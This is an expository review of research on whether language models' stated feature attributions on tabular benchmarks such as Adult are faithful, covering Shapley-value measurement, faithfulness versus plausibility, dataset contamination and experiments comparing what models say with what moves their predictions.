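# Feature attributions from language models on contaminated benchmarks: reasoning, prompt examples or familiarity with the dataset

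## What a feature attribution from a language model is, and where it can come from

A feature attribution is a score, sign or rank for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. If a program predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, its input features might be age, years of schooling and marital status, and an attribution might give schooling a large positive score and age a small one. Researchers have long computed such scores from outside the program, by varying the inputs and recording how the prediction changes. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer an easier method, because a user can ask which features mattered and the model will write an answer.

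These answers usually look sensible, but it is hard to tell whether they describe anything the model did to make a prediction. This is hardest with famous public datasets. Copies of them and tutorials about them have been on the web for years, so a model may well have learned from them in training.

The Adult dataset is the standard example. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists 48,842 rows and 14 columns of US census data from 1994, public since May 1996. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. In an appendix to *InterpreTabNet* (2024), a paper on interpretable models for tables, GPT-4 received the dataset's name, a list of its features and a request for the most important ones. It named eight plausible features, including years of education, marital status and capital gain, which is profit from the sale of assets. A slightly different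 request, which also asked for a text analysis, produced a list of all fourteen columns, including the "final weight", a census weighting factor that Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, describe as largely uncorrelated with the rest of the table.

### Four sources of one answer

Now suppose the prompt does contain a person to classify, and the model gives education, marital status and capital gain as its reasons. The most favorable explanation is computation on the case, in which the model combines the values in the row into a prediction and lists those that weighed most. The prompt may also include few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed before the case to be answered. If most of the high earners in them are married and hold degrees, the model can infer the list from the examples. World knowledge could also produce the list, since income tends to rise with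 education in almost any population, and someone who had never heard of Adult could name much the same features. Finally, the list could come from dataset familiarity, meaning knowledge of Adult itself, which can range from its individual rows to the findings people commonly report about it.

For Adult, those findings are easy to look up online. SHAP is both a family of attribution methods and a widely used software package, whose public documentation includes a tutorial on Adult, *Census income classification with scikit-learn*. According to the tutorial, marital status matters most on average, capital gain can matter more for a particular individual, and more years of education raise the chance of a high income. Those are the three features in question. A model trained on this page, or on a notebook like it, could repeat the conclusion without using any values from the prompt.

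In the *InterpreTabNet* example, the prompt described no person and included no solved cases, so GPT-4 could draw only on world knowledge and dataset familiarity, and its answer gives no way to tell the two apart. When a prompt also includes a row and some examples, a model can draw on all four sources, and it may well use them together.

Experiments can distinguish some of these sources. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes one that rules out the few-shot examples as the source of the model's answers. The experimenters held back every row of one class, gave the model all the rows of the remaining classes, and asked it to label the held-back rows. A method that learns only from the prompt has no examples of the missing label, so it should score about zero, as all eight conventional methods did. The LLM recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two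 datasets, one on iris flowers and one on breast cancer. The paper calls this direct evidence of memorisation. It is evidence of knowledge from outside the prompt, but some of that knowledge could be general if the class names carried their ordinary meaning. For example, a model could know that a tumour that is not benign is malignant without having seen this particular dataset.

*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) helps distinguish world knowledge from familiarity with the dataset. It compares an LLM given real feature names, such as "Glucose", with the same LLM given only column numbers as names. Real names help, even on newer datasets, including two synthetic ones from 2025 whose records could not have been in the training data. So memorised records are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, synthetic tables often imitate an older real one, so familiarity with the original might still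 help.

Three other public tables recur alongside Adult in this literature. Titanic lists the ship's passengers, and the task is to predict who survived. Iris gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and the task is to name the species. Credit concerns whether borrowers pay what they owe, but the name covers more than one table, so two papers' results on "Credit" may concern different data. *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with 10 features, while *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) takes its version from a 2009 source.

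### Four things that go by the name of an LLM attribution

Papers can mean quite different things by a feature attribution from an LLM. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what drove the prediction it explains, so the standard for faithfulness depends on whose prediction it explains, and on whether it explains a prediction at all.

**A measured attribution for the LLM's own prediction.** Here the researcher uses the LLM as a classifier without asking it for reasons. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, write a row of financial data into a prompt as a list of feature names and values, ask the model for a probability, then change the values and ask again. *TabSHAP* (2026) does something similar for LLMs with extra training on tables. It removes a whole feature at a time and measures how much the model's full distribution over answers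 shifts. It removes whole features because an entry such as "Age: 50" spans several tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes), and a score for part of the entry would mean little. Such an attribution is faithful if the features with high scores are the ones that actually affect this LLM's output.

A **stated attribution about the LLM's own prediction** is the model's written account of how much each feature counts in a decision it has made or is about to make. For example, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) asks a model choosing between two condos how heavily it weighs ceiling height or floor area. The answer is faithful if it matches the weights that govern the model's choices, even if those weights are odd.

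Some prompts that ask for a "self-explanation" don't ask for a feature attribution in this sense. The prompt in AlMarri and colleagues describes the task, names a single feature, and asks whether it will have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the classification. It includes no row of data and doesn't mention a prediction by the model. An LLM could therefore answer it correctly as a general question about companies and bankruptcy, even if the feature has the opposite effect on its own classifications.

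A language model can state a feature attribution for another model. Kroeger and colleagues, for example, have GPT-4 explain a logistic regression or a small neural network. The prompt gives 16 slightly altered versions of a case, with the other model's output for each, and asks which features matter most. Faithfulness here means that the attribution matches the other model, whose workings the experimenter can inspect, rather than the LLM's own workings. For the logistic regression, they compare the LLM's ranking with the coefficients. For the neural network, they change the features the LLM ranks highly and measure how much the output changes. Their sample prompts label the features A to F, so the LLM can make very little use of world knowledge.

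**A language model can state an attribution about a task from feature names alone.** In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) ask for an importance score between 0 and 1 for a feature such as blood pressure as a predictor of heart failure, and supply no data. GPT-4's answer about Adult is also of this kind. Such an attribution doesn't explain a prediction, so strictly speaking it has nothing to be faithful to. One can check whether the scores are accurate for a given dataset or fitted model, but as Jeong and colleagues point out, datasets with identical feature names can follow arbitrarily different distributions.

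A list of important features can therefore be accurate about a dataset but wrong about how an LLM made its predictions. For example, education, marital status and capital gain might accurately summarize the Adult data and a logistic regression fitted to it, even if the LLM relied on age.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Much of the measuring in this field relies on Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The features are treated like players who jointly produce a prediction, and each player receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

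$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The term in square brackets is how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

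In an invented example, a model predicts whether a person has a high income from two features, education and marital status. The probability it gives is 0.24 with neither feature, 0.40 with education alone, 0.50 with marital status alone and 0.70 with both.

| Order of joining | Education adds | Marital status adds |
|---|---|---|
| Education, then marital status | 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
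| Marital status, then education | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The two shares sum to 0.46, the full change in the prediction from 0.24 to 0.70. Exact Shapley values always sum to the full change. The two features also interact slightly in this example. Separately they would add 0.16 and 0.26, or 0.42 in total, and the remaining 0.04 appears only when both are present. The method splits that 0.04 evenly between them.

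In practice, $v(S)$ is awkward to compute because an LLM has no built-in way to turn a feature off. Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes the usual options, which are deleting the feature's text or replacing it with other text. Replacement avoids broken sentences but makes the score depend on the replacement text. AlMarri and colleagues take their replacements from five typical rows. Researchers must also choose what to record as the prediction, and Mindful Modeler notes that some commercial models do not provide access to the probabilities behind their words. AlMarri and colleagues have the LLM write its probability as a number, which any model can do, but that number may not match the model's internal probabilities.

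With 21 features there are over two million groups to try, so nobody tries them all. AlMarri and colleagues sample four random orderings, which still takes about 440 calls to the model for each row of their loan data.

Estimators that take shortcuts of this kind can disagree. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) compares six estimators on a small neural network for the Adult dataset. Three of them ranked age and capital gains highest. Another also stressed relationship and sex, a fifth favoured marital status and relationship, and the last gave most of the credit to capital gains and nearly equal credit to each of the other features. So when an LLM's stated attribution differs from a measured one, the difference may be partly due to error in the measurement.

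### Faithful and plausible

An attribution can convince people without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. Most later work uses this distinction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

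Jacovi and Goldberg advise against three ways of measuring faithfulness. The first is asking people to judge it by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The second is comparing explanations with answers that humans supply, which rewards a model for matching what people think it should do. The third is testing whether people make better decisions with the explanations. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

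A reader who finds the Adult list of education, marital status and capital gain convincing has measured its plausibility. A researcher who checks the list against the known importance of features in Adult has also largely measured plausibility, unless the model under study follows the pattern of the data.

The problem is worse for LLMs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that LLMs' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, and that most evaluations reward plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody observes the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ across tasks and models. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg think it more useful to ask how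 faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can nearly always find some input on which it fails.

### Contamination, memorisation and latent knowledge

Contamination is the presence of evaluation data, or descriptions of it, in a model's training data. It is a problem for evaluators because a high score may no longer reflect skill at the task. Silvestri and colleagues stress that prior knowledge of a dataset can raise a model's score even if the model cannot recite the data.

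Memorisation, the narrower notion, is the ability to reproduce training data word for word or value for value. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024), the second of two papers with that main title, counts a table as memorised if the LLM can consistently generate it. The reasoning is that a table's entries are partly random, and nobody consistently guesses random values they have not seen.

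A language model can be familiar with a dataset without being able to recite it. In the earlier paper, Bordt and colleagues separate knowledge about a dataset (its column names and the values a column can take), learning from it (its statistical relationships) and memorisation of its rows. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce the opening rows of Adult but not rows from elsewhere in the file, yet had learned how its columns relate to one another. This partial familiarity is probably what matters for feature attribution, because a model can name marital status as a driver of income without having memorised any complete row. It needs only the pattern, which can come from Adult itself or from somebody's description of it.

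The same paper describes several ways an LLM could fill in a missing value correctly. It may have memorised the row, learned the relationships in that dataset or carried them over from similar datasets, or it may simply be good at prediction in general. Bordt and colleagues think the last two are unlikely to be enough for every column, since most tables contain some feature with an unusual distribution. That check isn't available for attributions, because people tend to ask about features with obvious meanings.

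The first version of the paper by Silvestri and colleagues, from October 2025, makes a related distinction between syntactic contamination, which concerns the literal form of the data, and semantic contamination, which concerns their meaning. Completing an Adult row down to the exact census weight would suggest syntactic contamination. A model that has learned the link between marriage and income in Adult, perhaps from a tutorial, would fit the semantic kind, which is much harder to separate from world knowledge.

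That version also uses "latent knowledge" to mean a model's prior knowledge of a dataset. Other papers use the phrase for information that is present inside a model whether or not its output expresses it. The best-known source of this usage is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns and colleagues, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites among studies that look for internal representations of confidence or truthfulness. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) comes close to this usage. That paper is about using an LLM's knowledge to improve statistical models of tables, and it objects to methods that get at this knowledge only through generated text, because the result then varies from run to run. In what follows, latent knowledge means whatever a model brings from training and not from the prompt, including both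 world knowledge and dataset familiarity. The term does not imply that the model is holding something back.

### When an attribution counts as genuine

A workable test of whether an attribution is genuine is whether it changes when the decision rule it explains changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random ones and, in a separate experiment, trained it on shuffled labels. Some popular methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of the image. In their example, if an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the classifier is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

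Plunkett and colleagues applied the same logic to stated attributions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent's choices followed five randomly drawn attribute weights, which never appeared in the training data. The models could not guess these weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. In a separate session, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports had changed at least partly in line with their new weights.

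Passing the test does not show how the model produced its report. Singh and colleagues note that these models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happens, and Plunkett and colleagues also allow for this. But passing still rules out many other sources of an attribution, such as a recited list of features for the Adult dataset.

It also helps to keep contamination and unfaithfulness apart, because they are separate faults. Contamination concerns where the prediction came from, whereas unfaithfulness concerns whether the attribution gives a true account of it. All four combinations are possible:

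| | The stated attribution matches what drove the prediction | The stated attribution does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction comes from the prompt** | In the examples, unmarried people earn more. The model follows this pattern and names it. | The model follows the same pattern, but writes that being married raised its estimate. |
| **The prediction comes from familiarity with the dataset** | The model applies a link between marriage and income that it learned from Adult, and names marital status. | The model recalls the label of a row it has memorised, and writes that education decided the matter. |

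The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook. There the model relies on prior knowledge and reports this truthfully, so the attribution is an accurate account of the prediction. The problem is with the evaluation, because a good score on Adult would be weak evidence of how the model handles a table it has not seen before. The upper right cell shows that a model's account of itself can be false even when the dataset is new and uncontaminated.

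Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, produced both columns in the laboratory. They repeated the training on fictional characters with an open model of 32 billion parameters, training only its behaviour and saving copies along the way. The model chose accurately well before it described its choices accurately. In an early copy, the choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but the model's reports matched its own choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

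Atkinson and colleagues also tested models before any of this training, and all but the smallest described their choices better than chance. They suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. If so, the reports were accurate without drawing on the decisions. An experimenter could not detect this just by comparing reports with choices, and would have to change the rule to find out whether the reports follow the choices or only share a source with them.

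## Comparisons of what models say with what moves their predictions

The simplest way to check a stated attribution is to measure what moves the same model's predictions and compare the two. AlMarri and colleagues did this with four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three tables of financial data. The tasks, one for each table, were to predict which Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, which loans borrowers would repay, and which Hong Kong finance workers' licences would lapse within a month. The prompts contained no solved examples.

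The stated attributions were the models' one-word answers (positive, neutral or negative) about each feature's impact. The measured attributions were SHAP values, which the researchers computed for 250 rows of each table. To convert each feature's 250 values into one of the same three labels, they used the Pearson correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. For instance, if a model's SHAP values for profit fall as profit rises, profit has a negative impact on its predictions of bankruptcy.

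| Model | Agreement, sign only | Agreement when also asked for a rationale | Features matched, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 23, then 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21, then 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 14, then 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 11, then 14 |

The percentages are averages over the three tables, which have 20, 12 and 15 numerical features. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%.

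### How much the low agreement proves

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that LLMs given no solved examples cannot identify a feature's impact on classification. This seems fair for Qwen and Mistral, which did about as well as guessing. It is too strong for Gemma, which matched up to 27 features where guessing would match about 16. Asking for a rationale also had less effect than the averages suggest. Llama's total number of matches stayed at 21, while Mistral's rose from 3 to 7 of the 12 loan features but fell from 7 to 4 of the 20 bankruptcy features.

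A bigger problem is that the stated impact is a general claim about a feature, made without any data, while SHAP values explain individual rows. The correlation between a feature and its SHAP values connects the two but loses information. If a model predicts higher risk for both very low and very high debt, the correlation could be near zero, and the rule would then call debt neutral even if it dominated the predictions. The rule also ignores effect size. A feature that shifts the probability by a thousandth can still correlate strongly with its SHAP values, and then "neutral" counts as a wrong answer.

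The wording of the prompt may also have lowered agreement. The prompt's positive class is bankruptcy, and its question is what impact the feature will have "on the classification task". A model could call a profit ratio positive because profits are good for a company, or because the ratio is useful for classifying companies. For their most important bankruptcy feature, both Qwen and Mistral answered "positive" while the SHAP trend was strongly negative. The models may have been wrong about the feature, or they may have interpreted the question differently.

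The models were also poor classifiers. On the licence data, Llama and Qwen had ROC-AUC scores of 0.44 and 0.43. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A model that predicts badly can give the right general answer about a feature even when that answer doesn't match what moves its predictions. Such a mismatch is weak evidence on whether the model could report its own decisions if asked about them.

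AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "liabilities", influence the impacts that models state. They propose neutral names as a remedy but did not test them, so this explanation is still a guess.

They also compared the LLMs' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a conventional classifier made of many decision trees, and found a weak match. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The direction of a feature's effect agreed 55 to 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. This shows that the LLMs classify differently from LightGBM, but it has no bearing on faithfulness, because an LLM that followed an odd rule and described it perfectly would also disagree with LightGBM.

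*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from two months earlier, used the same loan data from the lending platform LendingClub. All three LLMs it tested predicted a lower chance of repayment at higher interest rates, as most people would expect. LightGBM, the conventional model, did the opposite, although it was the better predictor (ROC-AUC 0.73, against 0.61 to 0.67 for the LLMs).

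The paper compares the direction of effect that each LLM stated for two features with the trend in its SHAP values, and most of them match. All three LLMs said that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP trends matched this for two of them, but Gemma's SHAP values turned positive at high ratios. For sub-grade, LendingClub's detailed risk rating, the stated direction matched the SHAP trend in all three. Both features are easy, though, because their names nearly reveal the direction of the effect.

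The paper also argues that using no solved examples prevents contamination, and that its list-like prompts are unlikely to resemble the training data. The format may make word-for-word recall less likely, but LendingClub's records are public and widely used. If the prompt contains no labelled loans, the model has to use knowledge from its training to link a poor rating to risk, whether that knowledge is of lending in general or of this dataset.

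### Why it is hard to perturb a prompt

Correlated features also complicate the measurement in the loan data. A loan's grade was the most important feature for all three LLMs, but for LightGBM it ranked last of the ten features the paper tabulates, and sub-grade ranked first. A sub-grade includes the grade (B3 implies B), so two models that both rely on the credit rating can differ in which column appears more important. An LLM that names one column may therefore look wrong when the other has the higher measured importance.

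Replacing values can also create impossible inputs. A SHAP estimate mixes values from the row with values from a background sample, which can produce a loan with grade A and sub-grade G4, or a monthly instalment that does not fit the amount and the interest rate. An LLM's predictions for such loans may reveal little about how it treats real ones. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that a different background sample could change the attributions. Testing this would require many more LLM calls, since a single pair of model and table already took about 110,000, and the whole financial study about 1.3 million.

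*TabSHAP* avoids invented combinations by deleting a feature's name and value together. It scores each group $S$ of remaining features by how well the group preserves the model's answer:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}},P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the model's distribution over the possible answers when it sees the whole row, and $P_S$ is the distribution when it sees only the features in $S$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ when they do not overlap. A feature's importance is the average of $v$ over the sampled groups that contain it, minus the average over those that do not. This is a rough substitute for the full Shapley formula.

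The paper tests the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with extra training on Adult and on a table of heart disease patients. Deleting features in TabSHAP's order lowered the model's confidence in its original answer faster than deleting them at random or in order of importance for XGBoost, a conventional classifier. The test partly favours TabSHAP by design, because TabSHAP also scores features by deleting them. On Adult, the language model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.65 with XGBoost's. The language model put more weight on occupation and education, while XGBoost put more on hours worked per week.

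TabSHAP's scores have no sign, because the divergence measures how far an answer moves but not the direction. They could support a claim that marital status mattered, but not that being married raised the estimate. Deleting a field also leaves a gap in the record, and the gap itself may change the model's answer.

Even if an experimenter could remove a feature perfectly, a change in the output would not always be due to that feature. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and that deleting a comma can change its output. Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction.

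### Reasons given for a particular decision

Several studies avoid the mismatch between general claims and individual rows by asking the model for its reasons along with each decision. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) examines entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B answered yes or no and, in the same response, scored how much each field had contributed to the answer.

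The researchers then removed the highest-scoring fields in growing proportions, queried the model again each time, and plotted its performance. If the scores are faithful, performance should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. Averaged over ten datasets, the area was 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own field scores and 0.03 to 0.09 for methods that measure importance from outside the model. The test favors these external methods because they search for changes that alter the answer, which is close to what the test measures.

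The stated scores were also unstable, whichever measure they are judged against. Three styles of prompt produced rankings of the fields that correlated with one another at only 0.29 to 0.66 on average, depending on the model and the pair of prompts. When the models scored individual words instead, the field rankings implied by those scores were almost unrelated to the rankings the models had given directly.

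Even so, the stated scores helped narrow down which features to test. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, Ellmer, that runs an outside method on only the features a model names most often. It did nearly as well as the full outside method while using 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. When the features were whole fields, though, the shortlist kept at least half of them, so it did not have to be very accurate.

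Seven of the ten datasets are public, and the researchers created the other three so that the models could not have seen them. Two of the new ones, on fictional books and car parts, are fairly realistic. With solved examples in the prompt, ChatGPT-5's field scores gave areas of 0.06 and 0.09 on these two, within the range of 0.04 to 0.20 on the public ones. This comparison shows no sign that faithfulness depends on having seen the data, although the datasets differ in other ways.

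Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, distinguish two ways a feature can matter to a decision. A feature is necessary if changing it changes the decision, and sufficient if keeping it while hiding the others preserves the decision. Eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and rated the risk of 100 invented prompts. Each time, the model ranked its top three factors. In the adviser task, the average correlation between this ranking and the measured scores was 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. In the risk task, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency.

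In about 58% of the adviser decisions, at least one factor that the model left out scored higher than one it had named. This test is harsh because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 omitted factors with the lowest-scoring of three named ones. Each score also comes from at most three trials, so chance alone would produce some failures. The rates were lower for the risky prompts, at 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency, but those prompts contained only three or four factors each, which left few to omit.

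More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. It omitted a factor with higher sufficiency in 76% of adviser decisions with reasoning off and in 40% at the highest setting. The order of the three named factors did not improve as steadily. Measured importance also depended on how large a change the experimenters made. When they swapped a risky passage for another of the same type, the first and third factors on the model's list had almost the same effect on its rating.

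Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred each model's decision rule from its choices. Models chose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as the efficacy and safety of two drugs, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones correctly 80% of the time, so the models followed fairly consistent rules. The attribute a model named had the most influence under the fitted rule in 61% of cases.

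Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes had similar influence. Disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were nearly tied, and 11% in the quarter where one clearly led. Still, the fitted rule was often a better guide to what affected the choice than the model's stated reason. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the attribute picked by the rule changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

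Pawar and colleagues, like Freedman and Toni, used invented cases, so familiarity with a dataset can't explain the mismatches either group found. The problem also isn't limited to tables. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affect an answer with those that the explanation mentions, and found patterns of unfaithfulness in question answering too.

### Whether an explanation leaves something out

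A list of features is sufficient if the output stays the same for other inputs that share the listed values. Sufficiency is harder to define for a free-text explanation, which has no fixed set of values to hold constant. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) extend the idea to free text and prove that, unless an explanation completely determines the output, it can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

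Nguyen and colleagues propose a test in which the LLM supplies the inputs. The model first makes a prediction and explains it, then writes other inputs that would fit the same explanation and makes a prediction for each. If these predictions differ from the original, the explanation has left something out. Suppose a model predicts a high income and gives marriage and a university degree as the reasons. If it then makes up several married graduates and predicts low incomes for some of them, marriage and a degree cannot be its only reasons.

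LLM explanations generally failed this test, even though the models had chosen the inputs themselves. Larger and more accurate models did little better. However, an incomplete explanation is not necessarily false, and it may still be informative about the factors it includes.

### Evidence that models can report what moves them

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They use seven public datasets, including Adult and two well-known medical tables, Heart Disease and Pima Diabetes. A model classifies a person and explains its answer. Another LLM then predicts how the model will classify a second person from the same dataset, who differs from the first person in at most two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Because almost all the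 comparison cases are real records, the method largely avoids impossible combinations of values.

The result is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers, where $A$ is the accuracy of the predicting LLM:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. They helped most on the diabetes data (43% on average) and least on moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, but even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%. But for the models the paper tabulates, about 6 to 15% of explanations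 led all five predicting LLMs to the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced a larger gain for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. General knowledge about income or disease would not obviously produce this advantage, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

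But the borrowed explanations preserved roughly 88 to 95% of the gain, so the advantage is small. We would expect this if different models had learned much the same patterns, either from the world or from these famous datasets. The explanations may still be faithful, since the models may really use these shared patterns, but most of the explanations' predictive value does not require knowledge of the particular model.

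The clearest evidence of accurate reporting comes from models with decision rules that nobody could guess. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to follow random preferences assigned to fictional characters. They then trained the models to report the weights behind those preferences correctly for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the best result the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

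The improvement carried over to choices on behalf of 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is harder to interpret because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports about them, for example when a model chooses a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean. Training may only have taught the models to express that common sense more precisely.

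Models without such training did worse on a more demanding task. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could produce a small change to an input that would reverse their own answer. By default, they tended to propose changes so large that the reversal was trivial, and smaller changes were less likely to work. The models did not spontaneously try to predict their own responses, and instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results. This is compatible with the findings of Plunkett and colleagues, because a model may be able to report that it gives floor area a lot of weight without being able to work out how many square metres would change its answer.

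### Why a mismatch does not identify its source

Suppose a model attributes its prediction for a person in the Adult dataset to capital gain, but a careful measurement shows that the prediction depended on age instead. The attribution is unfaithful, but the comparison doesn't show whether the attribution came from familiarity with Adult, world knowledge, solved cases in the prompt or a wrong description of a real computation.

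Agreement with SHAP also doesn't show what knowledge a model's stated attributions come from. In the financial study by AlMarri and colleagues, every stated sign came from latent knowledge, because the prompt provided no other basis for it. Even perfect agreement with SHAP would have shown only that the models applied this knowledge consistently. To identify the knowledge, an experimenter would have to change one possible source at a time, for example by hiding the feature names or reversing the pattern in the solved cases, and see whether the statement changes.

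## Experiments that vary the examples in the prompt

Examples are the easiest source of an attribution to control, because the experimenter writes them. If an LLM's answer changes when the examples change, they must be at least part of its source. Kroeger and colleagues based a study on prompts with examples, first posted in 2023, in which they proposed using LLMs to explain other models. *In-Context Explainers*, as the latest version is titled, uses GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 to explain classifiers trained on five tabular datasets, including Adult and Credit, and on three collections of reviews.

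### Three prompts for explaining another model

For the simplest prompt, the researchers add small random amounts to a case's features 10,000 times. They keep the 16 altered versions about which the classifier is most confident, with equal numbers from each class where possible. By default, the prompt lists changes instead of values. For example, one line might show feature A going up by 0.26, feature C going down by 0.29 and the output staying the same. The researchers instruct GPT-4 to think about the question and then rank the most important features.

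In a guided version of this prompt, GPT-4 takes the features one at a time, rates each from 0 to 100, and inserts it into a running ranking.

The imitation prompt contains a few other cases instead of altered versions. Each case includes its feature values, the classifier's output and a finished ranking. A new case follows with its ranking left blank. The rankings come from one of six existing explainers: SHAP, four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each feature changes), and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the case.

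All three prompts for tables use letters in place of the feature names, so the study is a fairly clean test of whether an LLM can work out an attribution from the prompt alone. The study can't show what the same LLM would do with column names it recognises.

### How the study scores an explanation

A logistic regression has a reference ranking, which is its features in order of the size of their coefficients. Feature agreement is the share of the reference's top $k$ features that also appear in the explanation's top $k$. Rank agreement counts only the features that appear in the same position. In one of the paper's sample replies, about a classifier for blood donors, the reference ranking was A, C, B, D and GPT-4 answered A, B, C, D. It would score as follows:

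| Features compared | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Top 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

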